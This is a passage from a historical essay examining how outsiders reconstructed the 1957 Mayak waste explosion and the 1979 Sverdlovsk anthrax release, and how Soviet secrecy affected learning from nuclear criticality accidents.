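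| | Medvedev, 1976 | Trabalka and colleagues, 1980 | Soran and Stillman, 1982 | Soviet accounts from 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Near Blagoveshensk | Within 50 km of Kasli | Plant east of Kyshtym | Mayak, east of Kyshtym |
| Date | 1958 | Winter of 1957–58 | Late 1940s onwards | 29 September 1957 |
| Main cause | Buried waste overheated and erupted | Chemical explosion of high-level waste | River discharge, acid rain, perhaps a waste pond | Waste tank lost its cooling and exploded chemically |
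| Area | "Large" | Perhaps over 1,000 km² above fallout levels | Mainly the Techa valley | About 1,000 km² above the official limit |

The Oak Ridge scientists came closest. The tank's waste was short of caesium and rich in cerium-144, and Mayak normally stored such waste for about a year, which fits the estimate of 16 months. The group got the season wrong by a couple of months. Medvedev got the town and the year wrong and probably gave far too many deaths, but he was right about the essential point Hill had mocked, that stored nuclear waste had overheated and exploded.

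The explosion explains the contamination of Il'enko's lake less well. About 2 million curies left the Mayak site, and a twentieth of that was strontium-90 and its decay product in equal parts, so the whole trace received roughly 50,000 curies of strontium-90. The Oak Ridge group's lowest estimate for the lake alone was 100,000 curies. Much of the lake's strontium therefore probably came from somewhere else. Auerbach had suggested in 1979 that the plant had drained waste into it.

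Soran and Stillman were largely right about that kind of contamination. The waste in the Techa, the riverside villages evacuated before the explosion and the mud that blew off Lake Karachay in 1967 all fit their account. The Vanderbilt researchers described the region's history better than anyone who insisted on a single cause, because they supposed that the plant had released waste into the rivers many times and that there had also been an explosion.

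Soran and Stillman wrongly assumed that Mayak had copied Hanford, though they had some grounds for it. The American government had published a general account of its bomb project in 1945, Soviet spies had supplied more, and informants' descriptions of the Soviet separation plant closely resembled American designs. But Mayak used an acetate process, which left both a fuel and an oxidiser in the waste. When Soran and Stillman looked for an explosive at Hanford, they found only some ammonium nitrate that the plant had bought and never used. To explain how the chemical could have been at Mayak, they had to suppose that Soviet agents had learned of the stockpile and that Mayak had then adopted a process based on it.

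Other Americans reasoned the same way. In January 1978 Dale Myers, under secretary of the Department of Energy, wrote to Congressman Morris Udall that the department had no concrete information about Soviet waste practices in the 1950s but would assume they were much like its own. Myers added that the department's safety analysts could not conceive of a credible accident in which radioactive waste exploded. This was at most evidence about American waste, because nobody could say whether it also applied to the Soviet tanks without knowing what was in them.

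### What the CIA knew

The CIA received its first known report on 23 May 1958, less than eight months after the explosion. Soviet employees and visitors at the Brussels world's fair had independently said that people all over the Soviet Union knew about an accidental atomic explosion in Chelyabinsk province that spring. Many believed it had killed a large number of people, but most accepted a figure of several score.

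Better information followed in 1959. According to a March report, there had been an accident at an atomic plant near Kasli in the winter of 1957. Shops in Kamensk-Uralsky that sold milk and meat had closed, and fresh supplies had arrived by train and truck two days later. A few leading citizens had worn radiation counters, which angered the ordinary people who could not get them. The informant had named the right city, since the cloud did pass over that area. In August the agency heard that officials had resettled several communities because of contaminated soil.

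The most detailed early report dates from February 1961. Its source had heard that waste from a nuclear plant near Kyshtym had contaminated large areas north of Chelyabinsk. Health inspectors were checking the food that farmers brought to the city's market. The authorities had burned some villages and let the inhabitants take only the clothes they were wearing. The source had seen signs on a bridge over the Techa that forbade drinking the water. The source also knew that an explosion had wrecked part of the plant in March 1958, but not whether it was nuclear or chemical.

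By early 1961, the CIA knew the region, the approximate date, the evacuations and the food controls. Its files also contained a good deal of nonsense, including the red dust of 1960 and a claim that the Soviet Union had dropped a 20-megaton bomb on a specially built city full of goats and sheep. One useful report came in September 1976, two months before Medvedev's article. It described an explosion at Chelyabinsk-40 that lit up the sky, and a flimsy attempt by local newspapers to pass it off as northern lights. This independently supports the story that the press had blamed an aurora, although the informant had not seen the explosion and dated it to about 1956.

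None of these reports gave the cause, and the CIA still had not worked it out 20 years later. *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident*, a secret CIA memorandum from October 1978, refers to a "reactor accident". The acting director of scientific intelligence, who wrote it, called a massive explosion in a waste store "a scientifically incredible event" and thought that Medvedev had greatly exaggerated. The CIA knew that something serious had happened, but not that a waste tank had exploded, which would have been the most useful fact for anyone else who ran one.

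### Why officials kept quiet

The public learned of these files through a Freedom of Information Act request by Richard Pollock, director of Critical Mass, an American group critical of nuclear power. The CIA replied on 11 November 1977. It released 14 items, three of them press and broadcast reports, and blacked out parts of the other 11. It withheld 15 more documents entirely. For all 15 it cited an exemption that protects intelligence sources and methods and details of the agency's staff and organisation, and it claimed that most were also properly classified. A CIA spokesman told reporters that the released papers would have to stand on their own two feet.

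Pollock's group correctly charged that the agency had kept the accident secret for nearly 20 years. Many people have since claimed that the agency did so to protect the American nuclear industry. The 1978 memorandum is the best available evidence of the agency's motive, and it only partly supports that claim.

The CIA's own panel of nuclear advisers had suggested publishing an unclassified account. The acting director of scientific intelligence recommended against it for two reasons. Americans were arguing intensely about the safety of nuclear power and the long-term storage of waste, and the CIA might be drawn into the dispute. The agency was also under no pressure at the time to release more.

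The domestic debate therefore did influence the decision. But the concern stated in the memorandum was for the CIA, and there is nothing in it about protecting the industry. The advisers had wanted to publish to dispel what they considered wild stories about exploding waste. An official account dismissing those stories would probably have reassured the public about nuclear power, wrongly as it turned out, so the CIA would have had some reason to publish if its main aim had been to protect the industry.

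The memorandum explains a decision made in 1978, after the story was already public, but no released document explains the silence between 1958 and 1976. The United States had hardly any commercial nuclear power in 1958, and an intelligence agency needs no special motive to keep its informants' reports secret. Some of the withheld papers might show another reason, but for now the industry motive is a suspicion, while the wish to protect sources and stay out of a political fight is on record.

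### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

Sixty years after the explosion, outsiders noticed another release from the same area within days. At the beginning of October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a fission product with a half-life of about a year, at levels too low to harm anyone there. They found almost no other radioactive material with it, which suggested a plant that processes spent fuel rather than a reactor accident. French and German radiation agencies traced the winds back to the southern Urals, and Russia's weather service reported raised levels at a station near Mayak. Rosatom, the state company that owns Mayak, denied that the ruthenium had come from there. In 2019 Olivier Masson and many colleagues published an analysis of more than 1,300 measurements and concluded that Mayak was the most likely source.

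## How the Sverdlovsk release was proved

Foreigners could work out the Kyshtym accident from what Soviet ecologists had published, but there were no comparable publications about Sverdlovsk. The proof came from families' memories, a cemetery, a vets' report and organs that two pathologists had preserved, all inside a city closed to foreigners. An outside team took thirteen years to reach this evidence. Until then, the American government had only rather weak evidence for its correct claim that the anthrax came from a military facility, and a careful scientist who distrusted that evidence reached the wrong conclusion.

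### Rumours, then a second look

The story reached the West in October 1979, when Possev, a Russian émigré publication in Frankfurt, printed a short item saying that a germ accident had killed thousands. American intelligence had its own émigré source that month but was cautious. In papers collected by the National Security Archive, the CIA treated an accident at a weapons laboratory as one of several possible explanations. Its analysts would have been surprised if the Soviets were working with a germ for which they had no effective vaccine or antidote, and they found too little evidence to blame an illegal stockpile.

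Possev published a fuller account in January 1980, which Meselson (1988) summarises in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*. Working from rumours, its anonymous author correctly identified the city, the month, the disease, the military site and even the day the first patients went to hospital, 4 April. The author also wrongly reported an explosion, 30 to 40 new patients a day for a month and about a thousand deaths, and nobody in the West could yet tell which details were accurate.

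As these reports came in, American analysts went back through satellite pictures and intercepted signals from the previous spring. They found roadblocks, and what looked like decontamination trucks around Compound 19. They also found that the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, had visited the city. Analysts who search old pictures for signs of an accident will often find some, and the roadblocks could equally have been enforcing a ban on uninspected meat. The trucks and the visit are better evidence, since a defence minister would have little reason to visit over contaminated meat. By early March the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) also knew that many of the victims had worked at a ceramics factory near the military site.

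The Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* went to the American embassy in Moscow on 15 March 1980. The committee judged that the disease was probably inhalation anthrax and that it came from an accident at the military facility. It also saw a "high probability" that the facility still had an active weapons program.

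The State Department did not go that far. It accepted that the accident had involved biological warfare stocks, but found no adequate evidence that the facility was currently producing any. This made little difference to whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, which banned holding such stocks as well as producing them. Still, the State Department's reading was more careful, because the leak showed that the stocks existed but not when they were made.

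Two of the committee's arguments were weak. It inferred from the number of victims that the facility had held more anthrax than vaccine work or other peaceful research could need. Later calculations put this inference in doubt. The committee also found the official silence suspicious, on the view that Soviet authorities usually announced natural epidemics. But Meselson wrote that for years Soviet policy had been to withhold even ordinary health statistics.

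The length of the outbreak was harder to explain. American analysts believed that people had gone on dying for nearly two months, but specialists at the time thought that inhalation anthrax appeared within days. The analysts proposed that the cloud had killed the first victims and that the later ones had eaten meat from cattle it had infected. For several years, the Soviet and American governments both blamed meat for at least some of the deaths, apparently wrongly.

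### Why Meselson doubted the American account

Matthew Meselson had long supported the ban on biological weapons when the CIA asked him to review its evidence in 1980. According to the National Security Archive, he was sceptical from the start. Most of the reports came second-hand from Soviet doctors, and none described intestinal anthrax. The American explanation included people who had eaten infected meat, so there should have been some intestinal cases. Meselson took their absence from the reports as a sign that the sources did not know enough about the disease to say where it had come from.

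Meselson grew more doubtful because of a second accusation, the Reagan administration's charge that Soviet allies in Southeast Asia were using a fungal poison, "yellow rain", as a weapon. He took part in investigations of the charge, which turned out to be unsubstantiated. The agencies behind it also vouched for the anthrax story, and most of their evidence was secret, so outsiders had to take it on trust.

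The Soviet explanation also had precedents, which Meselson set out in 1988. The Soviet Union had reported 2,607 anthrax outbreaks among livestock in the 1970s. In 1952 a single badly sterilised lot of imported bone meal had infected hundreds of pigs in Ohio and neighbouring states. In the Russian city of Yaroslavl in 1927, doctors had diagnosed intestinal anthrax in 27 people, probably from sausage, and all of them died. It was therefore quite believable that a bad batch of animal feed had led to dozens of human deaths. Once anthrax has spread through the body, doctors can hardly tell from the symptoms whether the patient ate the bacteria or inhaled them, because the same toxin does the damage.

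The length of the outbreak was another good reason for doubt. By the usual estimate of the incubation period, people exposed to a single cloud would not still have been falling ill in the middle of May.

### Three days in Moscow

Meselson had been asking Soviet officials for access since 1983. In August 1986 they let him question the four doctors, though only in Moscow. The doctors often gave him the documents he asked for, including original warning leaflets, one of their autopsy photographs and an official May 1979 report on the outbreak, signed by Peter Burgasov, the deputy health minister who had been in charge.

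Meselson questioned what he was told, adding queries in brackets to his notes. When the doctors estimated that hundreds or even thousands of people had eaten infected meat, he added "how?" When they said that 70% of the patients lived in the southern half of the city, he wondered whether they had lived there or only gone to hospital there. He wrote that he was not a specialist in the relevant fields, and he arranged to bring people who were.

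Back in Washington that September, he told American officials that neither side had explained the outbreak satisfactorily, but that the Soviet account "seemed to hang together". The State Department complained that he had not pursued the tough questions.

In April 1988 two of the doctors came to the United States with a Soviet colleague and presented their case to more than 200 scientists and arms-control specialists. Meselson and three others who took part in the meetings later wrote that they had thought the case plausible but in need of more evidence from autopsies and from the pattern of illness.

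Meselson went further in print that September, calling the Soviet account "plausible and consistent" with earlier outbreaks and saying that the American version needed a careful and objective review. He thought continued Soviet openness could remove any remaining reasonable doubt that the outbreak was natural. In 1989, according to the National Security Archive, he testified to the Senate that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation. By then, CIA analysts had written their own review of the Soviet presentations, titled "The Deception Continues".

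### How a partial opening misled him

The doctors chose everything they showed Meselson, though much of it was probably genuine. They stressed that the inner surface of the lungs was undamaged, which sounded like evidence against inhalation. But according to his notes, they also told him that lymph nodes throughout the body cavity, including those around the lungs, were black and dead. Six years later, damaged nodes in the chest became the main medical evidence that the victims had inhaled the spores. In his 1988 summary, Meselson mentioned only the nodes that drain the intestines.

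Meselson also had no addresses for the patients. The doctors said only which half of the city patients came from and what share of the cases came from one factory. That was too coarse to show whether the cases were scattered around private meat sellers or lay along a line. A street map of each patient's home and workplace could have shown this fairly quickly, but Meselson could not draw one without going to Sverdlovsk or getting a patient list.

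He could therefore reasonably say that infected meat was a possible cause. But to say that the evidence supported it, he had to rely on evidence that the Soviet side had selected and that he could not check. Three days of patient answers probably made the story more believable than Tass articles could, because people who are hiding something do not usually invite questions.

Some of the doctors may have believed what they said. One of the four in Moscow, Olga Yampolskaya, had treated victims in the intensive care unit in 1979. She later joined Meselson's team in Sverdlovsk and co-authored both main papers that disproved the meat story.

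### Reporters, a president and a general

Russian journalists reopened the case in 1990, Zenova in the weekly Literaturnaya Gazeta and Sergey Parfenov in the magazine Rodina. In these and later articles, doctors from the city questioned the official explanation. Officers at Compound 19 told reporters that in 1979 they had been developing a better anthrax vaccine but knew of no escape. This conceded much more than the Soviet government had in 1987, when it declared to other members of the Convention that the facility studied how diseases spread and held no pathogens. The declaration may have been true in 1987, but it left out the institute's work with anthrax at the time of the outbreak.

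In September 1990 CIA analysts noted that Yeltsin's long connection with Sverdlovsk might force a new official explanation. Late in 1991 Yeltsin ordered his adviser on ecology and health to find out how the epidemic started. In February 1992 he told US President George Bush that an accident at a biological weapons installation had caused the epidemic. A law of 4 April granted pensions to the victims' families, and on 27 May a newspaper published the interview in which he described the KGB's admission.

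Yeltsin's admission that his own country had broken a treaty and lied about it was good evidence, but it did not settle where the infection came from. He was repeating what the KGB had told him, he had an interest in discrediting the Soviet order he had replaced, and he gave no date for the release. One of his own officials also disagreed with him. In September 1992 General Anatoly Kuntsevich, who headed the president's committee on chemical and biological disarmament, publicly doubted that the infection had come from the military facility. His committee promised an investigation but had published no result two years later.

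### What the pathologists had kept

The political change opened the city. In April 1992 Meselson got an invitation to bring a team, and he spent two weeks there in June. He went with Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist; Martin Hugh-Jones, a professor of veterinary medicine; David Walker, a pathologist; and two other physicians, including Yampolskaya.

Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had taken part in the autopsies in 1979. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, but the pathologists still had notes and preserved organs and tissue from 42 of the dead. Meselson (1993) notes in *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* that the two had already submitted papers to a Russian journal concluding that the victims had inhaled the bacteria. Walker and Yampolskaya re-examined the material with them, and the four published the results in March 1993.

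The pathologists' argument that the victims inhaled anthrax depends on lymph nodes, which filter the fluid that drains from nearby tissue. Bacteria that enter through the gut should first reach the nodes around the intestines, while those that enter through the lungs should first reach the nodes in the chest. In *Pathology of inhalational anthrax in 42 cases from the Sverdlovsk outbreak of 1979*, Abramova, Grinberg and colleagues (1993) report bleeding in the chest nodes of all 42 victims but inflamed nodes around the intestines in only nine.

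In 39 of the 42 bodies, the intestines had several patches of bleeding, which someone who saw only photographs could easily have mistaken for the place where the disease began. The pathologists concluded that most or all of these patches formed later, after the bacteria reached the intestines through the blood. The same spread caused bleeding around the brain in 21 victims, although no one thinks the infection began there.

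The four acknowledged one weakness in this evidence. Nobody had published a comparable series of autopsies on people known to have caught anthrax from food, so they had to infer what such bodies would look like. The contrast between 42 and nine is hard to explain in any other way, but it helps that the next piece of evidence did not depend on medicine.

The pathologists' work may also have helped the cover story. In a letter in the Meselson Archive, Abramova and Grinberg wrote that they had made practically all of a collection of autopsy slides, and that they had told Vladimir Nikiforov's son this. The pictures Nikiforov showed in Moscow and America to illustrate the meat story may have come from this collection, although neither pathologist believed that story.

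### Putting the victims on a map

The autopsies showed how the victims had caught anthrax but not where it had come from. To find the source, the team needed to know where each victim had been in early April 1979 and compare this with weather records. Larisa Mishustina, a member of parliament, gave them the government's list of the dead, which included addresses. Guillemin directed interviews with relatives and friends of 43 people on the list, and with nine survivors or their families. Burgasov, who had presented the meat story abroad, supplied documents on the livestock deaths. The weather records came from an American research centre in Boulder, Colorado, which held the routine observations from Sverdlovsk's airport.

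Meselson and colleagues knew where 66 patients, including some survivors, lived and worked. They mapped daytime workers at their workplaces, and pensioners, night workers, the unemployed and people on holiday at their homes. They placed soldiers' families and reservists in the military compounds. This put 57 of the 66 patients in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, running south-south-east from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Three others worked elsewhere but lived in the strip, bringing the total to 60.

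Placing those three at their homes improved the fit after the fact, but 57 out of 66 would have been striking without that change, since the strip probably held only a few per cent of the city's 1.2 million people. Most of the six exceptions, who included a truck driver, a pipe layer and a telephone worker, had plausible reasons to have passed through it. The meat story could explain a cluster at one factory, if that factory had received a bad carcass, but not cases spread along a line.

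Livestock deaths extended the same line far beyond the city. Anthrax had killed animals in six villages, all along the strip's axis, the farthest being Abramovo, 50 kilometres from Compound 19. A commission of vets and local officials reported in April 1979 that seven sheep and a cow had died or had to be slaughtered there, and the team found the owners of six of the sheep, who confirmed it. The owners also said that nobody in the village had caught anthrax, which is odd if diseased animals were the source, because the people who kept and handled them should have been in the most danger.

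The veterinary records weakened one of the better arguments for the Soviet account, that animals had started dying before people. Some documents mention a sheep slaughtered in one village on 28 March and another that died in Abramovo on 3 April, but the team found no recorded diagnosis for either. The first livestock deaths with a documented diagnosis of anthrax came on 5 April, a day after the first person fell ill.

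Patients who were not normally in the strip made it possible to date the release. Nine of the 66 patients neither lived nor regularly worked in the southern part of the city, and five of those nine were the reservists whose classes at Compound 32 began on 2 April. If the reservists caught anthrax there, the release cannot have happened before that morning. The first recorded patient fell ill on 4 April, so it cannot have happened much later either.

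The cloud could have followed the line of cases only if the wind blew from between north-west and north. Between the start of the classes and the first illness, the airport recorded such a wind only on 2 April, from four in the morning until seven in the evening. During the rest of the month, fewer than 2% of its reports showed a wind from that direction.

Each part of this evidence can be disputed. The families were recalling an ordinary week from thirteen years earlier, and the wind was measured at an airport 10 kilometres east of the ceramics factory. But the vets who recorded the sheep cases in 1979 did not know the reservists' timetable, and neither they nor the families were likely to have known the wind direction at the airport that Monday. If contaminated meat had caused the outbreak, there would be no reason for the line of cases to match the wind on the only day consistent with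 the evidence from the reservists and the first patient. The wind at a randomly chosen time in the rest of April would have had less than a one in fifty chance of matching.

The strip of cases began at Compound 19. If the wind had carried the spores from a source further north, people upwind of the compound should have been infected too. The compound was also the only place on the line where the army was known to have worked with anthrax.

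### Why the cases did not cluster at the gate

Many of the victims had worked at the ceramics factory almost 3 kilometres from Compound 19. An objection in the Russian press in 1992 was that a leak from the compound should have struck hardest right beside it, but this does not account for how a cloud changes as it travels.

A cloud grows thinner as it moves downwind because it spreads out, both sideways and upwards. Meselson and colleagues calculated that a person on its centre line 3 kilometres away would have received a fortieth of the dose of a person 300 metres away. But the cloud was also much wider by then and passed over more people. When they added up the dose across its whole width, the total had fallen only to a quarter. The two figures together imply that the cloud had become about ten times as wide. In arbitrary units:

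- at 300 metres: a dose of 40 × a width of 1 = 40
- at 3 kilometres: a dose of 1 × a width of 10 = 10

About 450 of the factory's workers shared one large undivided building, and ten of the patients came from there. If people had instead been spread evenly over the ground, and if each person's risk rose in proportion to the dose, a stretch of street near the factory would have had a quarter as many cases as an equal stretch near the compound.

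The data are also least complete close to the source. The team did not know where in the two compounds people had been when the cloud passed, so the shortage of cases there may be partly due to missing information.

None of the patients the team traced was younger than 24, although the district had children and schools, and this remains unexplained. The Soviet doctors' explanation was that children ate inspected meat at school. Meselson and his colleagues suggested that few young people happened to be in the cloud's path, or that older people may catch inhalation anthrax more easily. The second idea has some support from outbreaks in Russian villages early in the twentieth century, which also spared the young.

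### How much escaped

The 1994 study established the place and day of the release but not the amount. Meselson and his colleagues estimated from the number of cases at the factory that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram had been released. American government estimates were thousands of times higher. A 1981 Army paper gave a figure of tens of kilograms, and the DIA said publicly in 1986 that it might have been as much as 10 kilograms. According to the National Security Archive, William Patrick, a veteran of the old American weapons program, recalled that he and other experts "hooted" when Meselson presented his figures.

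Estimates of the size of the release differ largely because nobody knows how likely a very small exposure is to infect a person. The only large experiments used monkeys, and they gave conflicting results. If a few people are unusually vulnerable, a much smaller release would explain the deaths than if everybody is equally resistant. Meselson and his colleagues got their range by trying both assumptions. Some of the early American estimates may also have been too high because the reported death tolls were too high. An Air Force summary from about September 1980 quoted figures of up to 2,000 deaths.

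In the 1980s the amount of anthrax released seemed to show whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, since a vaccine laboratory has no use for kilograms of it. The 1994 study undercut this reasoning by estimating that a small release could have caused the deaths. But the amount released is only a minimum for what was in the building. The evidence that Compound 19 belonged to an offensive program comes from Yeltsin and from Alibek, who described it as a production plant. Meselson and his colleagues wrote that it remained to be learned what work the compound had been doing.

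### Ten weeks and several strains

Specialists outside Russia now treat the cause as established. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) counts Sverdlovsk among seven well-studied outbreaks with a laboratory origin. Some Russian officers and writers still deny this, and a few of their arguments need an answer.

The most detailed denial is *Biological Subversive Activity in the Urals* (Petrov, Supotnitskiy and Ve, 2001), a Moscow newspaper article that blames foreign saboteurs. It argues that a single release should have produced all its patients within about a week, whereas the epidemic lasted 69 days, from 4 April to a last death on 12 June. It also uses the same airport records as the 1994 study and the same figure of 2%, and takes this figure to mean that practically no wind blew from Compound 19 towards the stricken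 district in April. It concludes that people who fell ill there in later weeks could not have caught anthrax from the compound.

This would follow only if people fell ill almost as soon as they breathed in the spores. If they were all infected on 2 April, the wind on later days does not matter. The dispute depends on how long the disease can take to appear. Petrov and colleagues maintain that no American military research had found a delay of more than six days. They accuse Meselson of taking his figure of 43 days from an experiment in a wool mill, where monkeys breathed contaminated air for weeks.

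Meselson and his colleagues had counted the days from the release to the last illness they recorded. Critics could fairly have called this circular, because the count assumes the single release it is meant to support. Independent evidence comes from experiments on monkeys, published from the 1950s onwards, in which the disease took between two and about 90 days to appear. The delay tended to be longer at lower doses. Even a death on 12 June, 71 days after the release, would fall within that range.

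Later mathematical work supports this. *Modeling the Incubation Period of Inhalational Anthrax* bases its model on how the bacteria grow in the body, and its predictions agree well with the Sverdlovsk cases and the limited data from animals. The most common incubation period in Sverdlovsk was nine or ten days, so the old estimate of two to six was too short even for a typical patient. That estimate had misled the American analysts into adding infected meat to their explanation, and had given Meselson a reason to doubt them.

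Petrov and colleagues also cite, as evidence of sabotage, the recollection of a former city health official. He said that the Voice of America, the American government's radio station, had reported an anthrax release on 5 April 1979, before any doctor in Sverdlovsk had made the diagnosis. This seems hard to reconcile with the CIA's secret reports from that October, which still describe the accident as a rumour and mention anthrax only as a possibility.

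In his 1998 interview General Yevstigneyev also said that foreign experts had found four strains of anthrax in the victims, and that a single release could not explain them. Petrov and his co-authors add that the strains came from North America and South Africa. The claim of multiple strains has more substance, because American researchers tested preserved tissue in the 1990s and found signs of more than one strain.

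In *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (mBio, 2016), Sahl, Pearson and colleagues sequenced DNA from the preserved tissue of two victims. The preservative had damaged the DNA, and only about 1.2% of the sequenced material came from the bacterium, but this was enough to cover almost its entire genome. They compared it with the genomes of 193 other strains. The closest relatives were two Asian vaccine strains, one of them Russian, and most of the related wild strains came from Eastern Europe. The bacteria in the two victims were almost identical, and neither sample showed a mixture of strains.

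This rules out a foreign origin for those two infections. Sahl and colleagues note that it does not rule out several strains in the outbreak as a whole. Earlier tests had also found no mixture of strains in these two victims, and the samples from the other victims contained too little DNA to sequence.

But even if there were several strains, the official explanations would still fail. A laboratory can keep more than one strain, and the number of strains does not change where the victims were on 2 April or which way the wind was blowing. Several strains would also contradict the Soviet doctors' claim that the feed, the meat and the patients all carried the same one.

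## What secrecy did to learning from accidents

The Soviet state kept its account of the Mayak explosion from the outside world for almost 32 years and told a false story about Sverdlovsk for more than a decade. It is hard to show that this secrecy led to further accidents, because plants in open industries repeat their accidents too, and managers who know exactly what went wrong may still do nothing about it. Secrecy harmed learning only where it kept a lesson from someone who could have used it.

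### Seven chain reactions at Mayak

No other waste tank is known to have exploded at Mayak, so the 1957 explosion alone is little evidence of how well the plant learned from accidents. Its criticality accidents are a better test, because it had seven between 1953 and 1968. A criticality accident is an unintended nuclear chain reaction, which can start when too much plutonium or enriched uranium collects in one vessel. There is usually no large explosion. The liquid in the vessel heats up, foams and spurts out until too little remains to keep the reaction going, but by then anyone standing close may have received a fatal dose of radiation.

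Whether a chain reaction keeps going depends heavily on the shape of the vessel. Most neutrons in a thin tube or a flat slab escape through the walls before they can split another atom, but enough stay inside a wide, squat vessel to sustain the reaction.

*A Brief History of Nuclear Criticality Accidents in Russia* (Vargo, 1999) uses notes taken at a safety course in Russia to describe 14 accidents from 1953 to 1997, half of them at Mayak. *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) had better material, because the Russian members of the team used the original notes and questioned people who remembered the events. The table's first three rows follow the later review, and the other four follow Vargo.

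| Date | What went wrong | Alarm | Worst harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1953 | Someone moved plutonium solution without recording it | No | One operator lost both legs |
| April 1957 | Uranium built up unseen inside a vessel | No | One death |
| January 1958 | A team tipped a test vessel to empty it faster | No | Three deaths |
| December 1960 | Plutonium records were badly wrong | Yes | Doses up to 5 rads |
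| September 1962 | Scrap held more plutonium than staff assumed | Yes | No abnormal doses |
| December 1965 | Staff put too much uranium scrap in a dissolver | Yes | Doses of 0.03 rads |
| December 1968 | Staff poured plutonium-rich solvent into an unsafe vessel | Yes | One death; one operator lost both legs |

(Vargo's entry for 1962 contradicts itself, since it mentions an alarm but also says that the facility had no system to detect a chain reaction.)

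In the 1953 accident, the log showed a vessel as empty when it held five litres of plutonium solution. Two operators added another 26 litres, and the liquid foamed and grew hot. Nobody had trained them to recognise a chain reaction, so they diluted the solution, finished their shift and reported nothing. The accident came to light two days later, when one of the operators fell ill.

Investigators then worked out how much plutonium solution it took to start the reaction. But four years later, when an accident happened in a uranium building at the same plant, the operators there still had no alarm and no training in criticality. Uranium had formed a hard crust inside a vessel that they could not easily inspect. Two months earlier, the plant had stopped scrubbing such vessels and begun rinsing them with acid, partly to save time. It is unclear whether the people in charge of that building had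 ever heard about the 1953 accident at their own plant.

In response to the 1957 death, the plant added a radiation meter, rewrote the instructions and trained the operators. It also built a test rig to measure how much uranium solution would start a chain reaction in vessels of different sizes, because Russia had no directly applicable measurements. Two months after the rig began running, an accident killed three of the people using it. They had unbolted a large vessel to pour out the remaining solution by hand, and their bodies reflected enough neutrons back into the liquid to start a reaction. The plant then dismantled the rig and ended the experiments.

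American laboratories had been experimenting with such solutions since at least 1949. The two rival weapons programs were unlikely to share their measurements, so each had to make its own, at some risk to its staff. Secrecy between the two countries may have contributed more to the deaths in 1958 than secrecy inside Mayak did.

By the end of 1960 at least part of Mayak had criticality alarms, and they seem to have worked. The next three accidents in the table hurt almost nobody. In 1968 the alarm sounded and everyone left, but the shift supervisor went back in and tipped the vessel to pour some of the liquid down a drain. This set off a second burst of radiation, which killed him. McLaughlin and colleagues list no later criticality accidents at Mayak.

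The plant was much slower to replace its vessels. The accidents of 1962 and 1965 both happened in dissolver tanks 45 centimetres across, after staff had loaded them with too much scrap. Vargo concludes that equipment of a safe shape could have prevented nine of the 14 Russian accidents. Mayak's managers already knew about the problem, since the widespread use of unsafe vessels was one of their reasons for building the test rig. But wide vessels hold more liquid, and McLaughlin and colleagues report that throughput had determined the design of the uranium equipment. Pressure to produce probably explains why the managers kept using vessels they knew to be dangerous, and secrecy does not.

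### Warnings between plants

Secrecy is a more likely explanation for mistakes that were repeated at different plants. The Siberian Chemical Combine, which made plutonium in the closed city of Tomsk-7, had four criticality accidents between 1961 and 1978.

The 1963 accident at Tomsk-7 repeated an error from Mayak. In December 1960, some of the solution at Mayak surged out of its vessel into the connecting pipes, which stopped the reaction. When staff later switched off the vacuum system, the solution ran back and the reaction restarted. In December 1963, staff at Tomsk-7 waited until a series of bursts seemed to have ended, then switched off their vacuum system, with the same result. Mayak could have warned them in one sentence, but neither review mentions whether anyone did.

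Accidents caused by the slow buildup of uranium recurred more widely. After the uranium crust at Mayak in 1957, uranium built up unnoticed in the oil of a pump at Tomsk-7 in 1961, in a trap behind other equipment there in 1963, and in the water reservoir of a pump at the Electrostal fuel plant in 1965. It happened again in 1997 at a fuel plant in Novosibirsk, where sediment had been collecting in two tanks for more than ten years. Workers removed nearly 155 kilograms of it. Military secrecy is at best part of the explanation, since two of these accidents were at fuel plants and the last happened five years after the Soviet Union ended. In most of these cases, the plant also had no instrument or routine check that would have shown the buildup.

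Weapons plants in the United States were also secret, but the country's laboratories published accounts of their criticality accidents. In a foreword to the review by McLaughlin and colleagues, Hugh Paxton of Los Alamos writes that publishing an account of one serious accident there revealed obscure causes that specialists then had to consider. William Stratton, also of Los Alamos, collected all the available accounts in a report first issued in 1967.

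American plants still had seven such accidents while processing nuclear material, compared with 13 in Russia, and three of the seven were at the same plant in Idaho. One American case closely resembles the likely error at Compound 19. In June 1958, a night supervisor at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge found uranium solution leaking into a pipe. Accounts conflict on whether the next supervisor heard about the leak, but nobody wrote it in the log. That afternoon, workers began draining what they thought was water into a drum, but uranium solution came out first. Seven people received significant radiation doses.

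Russian and American plants improved at about the same time. Ten of the 13 Russian accidents had happened by the end of 1965, and six of the seven American ones by the end of 1964. If publishing accidents had been decisive, the American plants should have improved noticeably sooner. The totals are harder to compare without knowing how much material each country processed. Five of the nine deaths in the worldwide record were at Mayak. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020) credits shared lessons for part of the later decline, along with common standards, better equipment and stronger oversight, but does not separate their effects.

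Publication also fails to prevent accidents when people ignore what they could have read. In June 1997 a researcher at Arzamas-16, the Russian weapons laboratory in Sarov, assembled pieces of uranium and copper by hand to save time, although the rules required remote control. He died three days later. Vargo notes that the accident resembled those at Los Alamos in 1945 and 1946, which Stratton had described in print thirty years earlier.

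### The 1993 explosion at Tomsk-7

On 6 April 1993 a tank exploded at the Tomsk-7 plant. According to the IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in the Reprocessing Plant at Tomsk* (1998), the blast blew off the concrete cover and spread contamination as far as 28 kilometres. The accident seems very similar to the 1957 Kyshtym explosion, which was also chemical and also happened at a plant that extracted plutonium.

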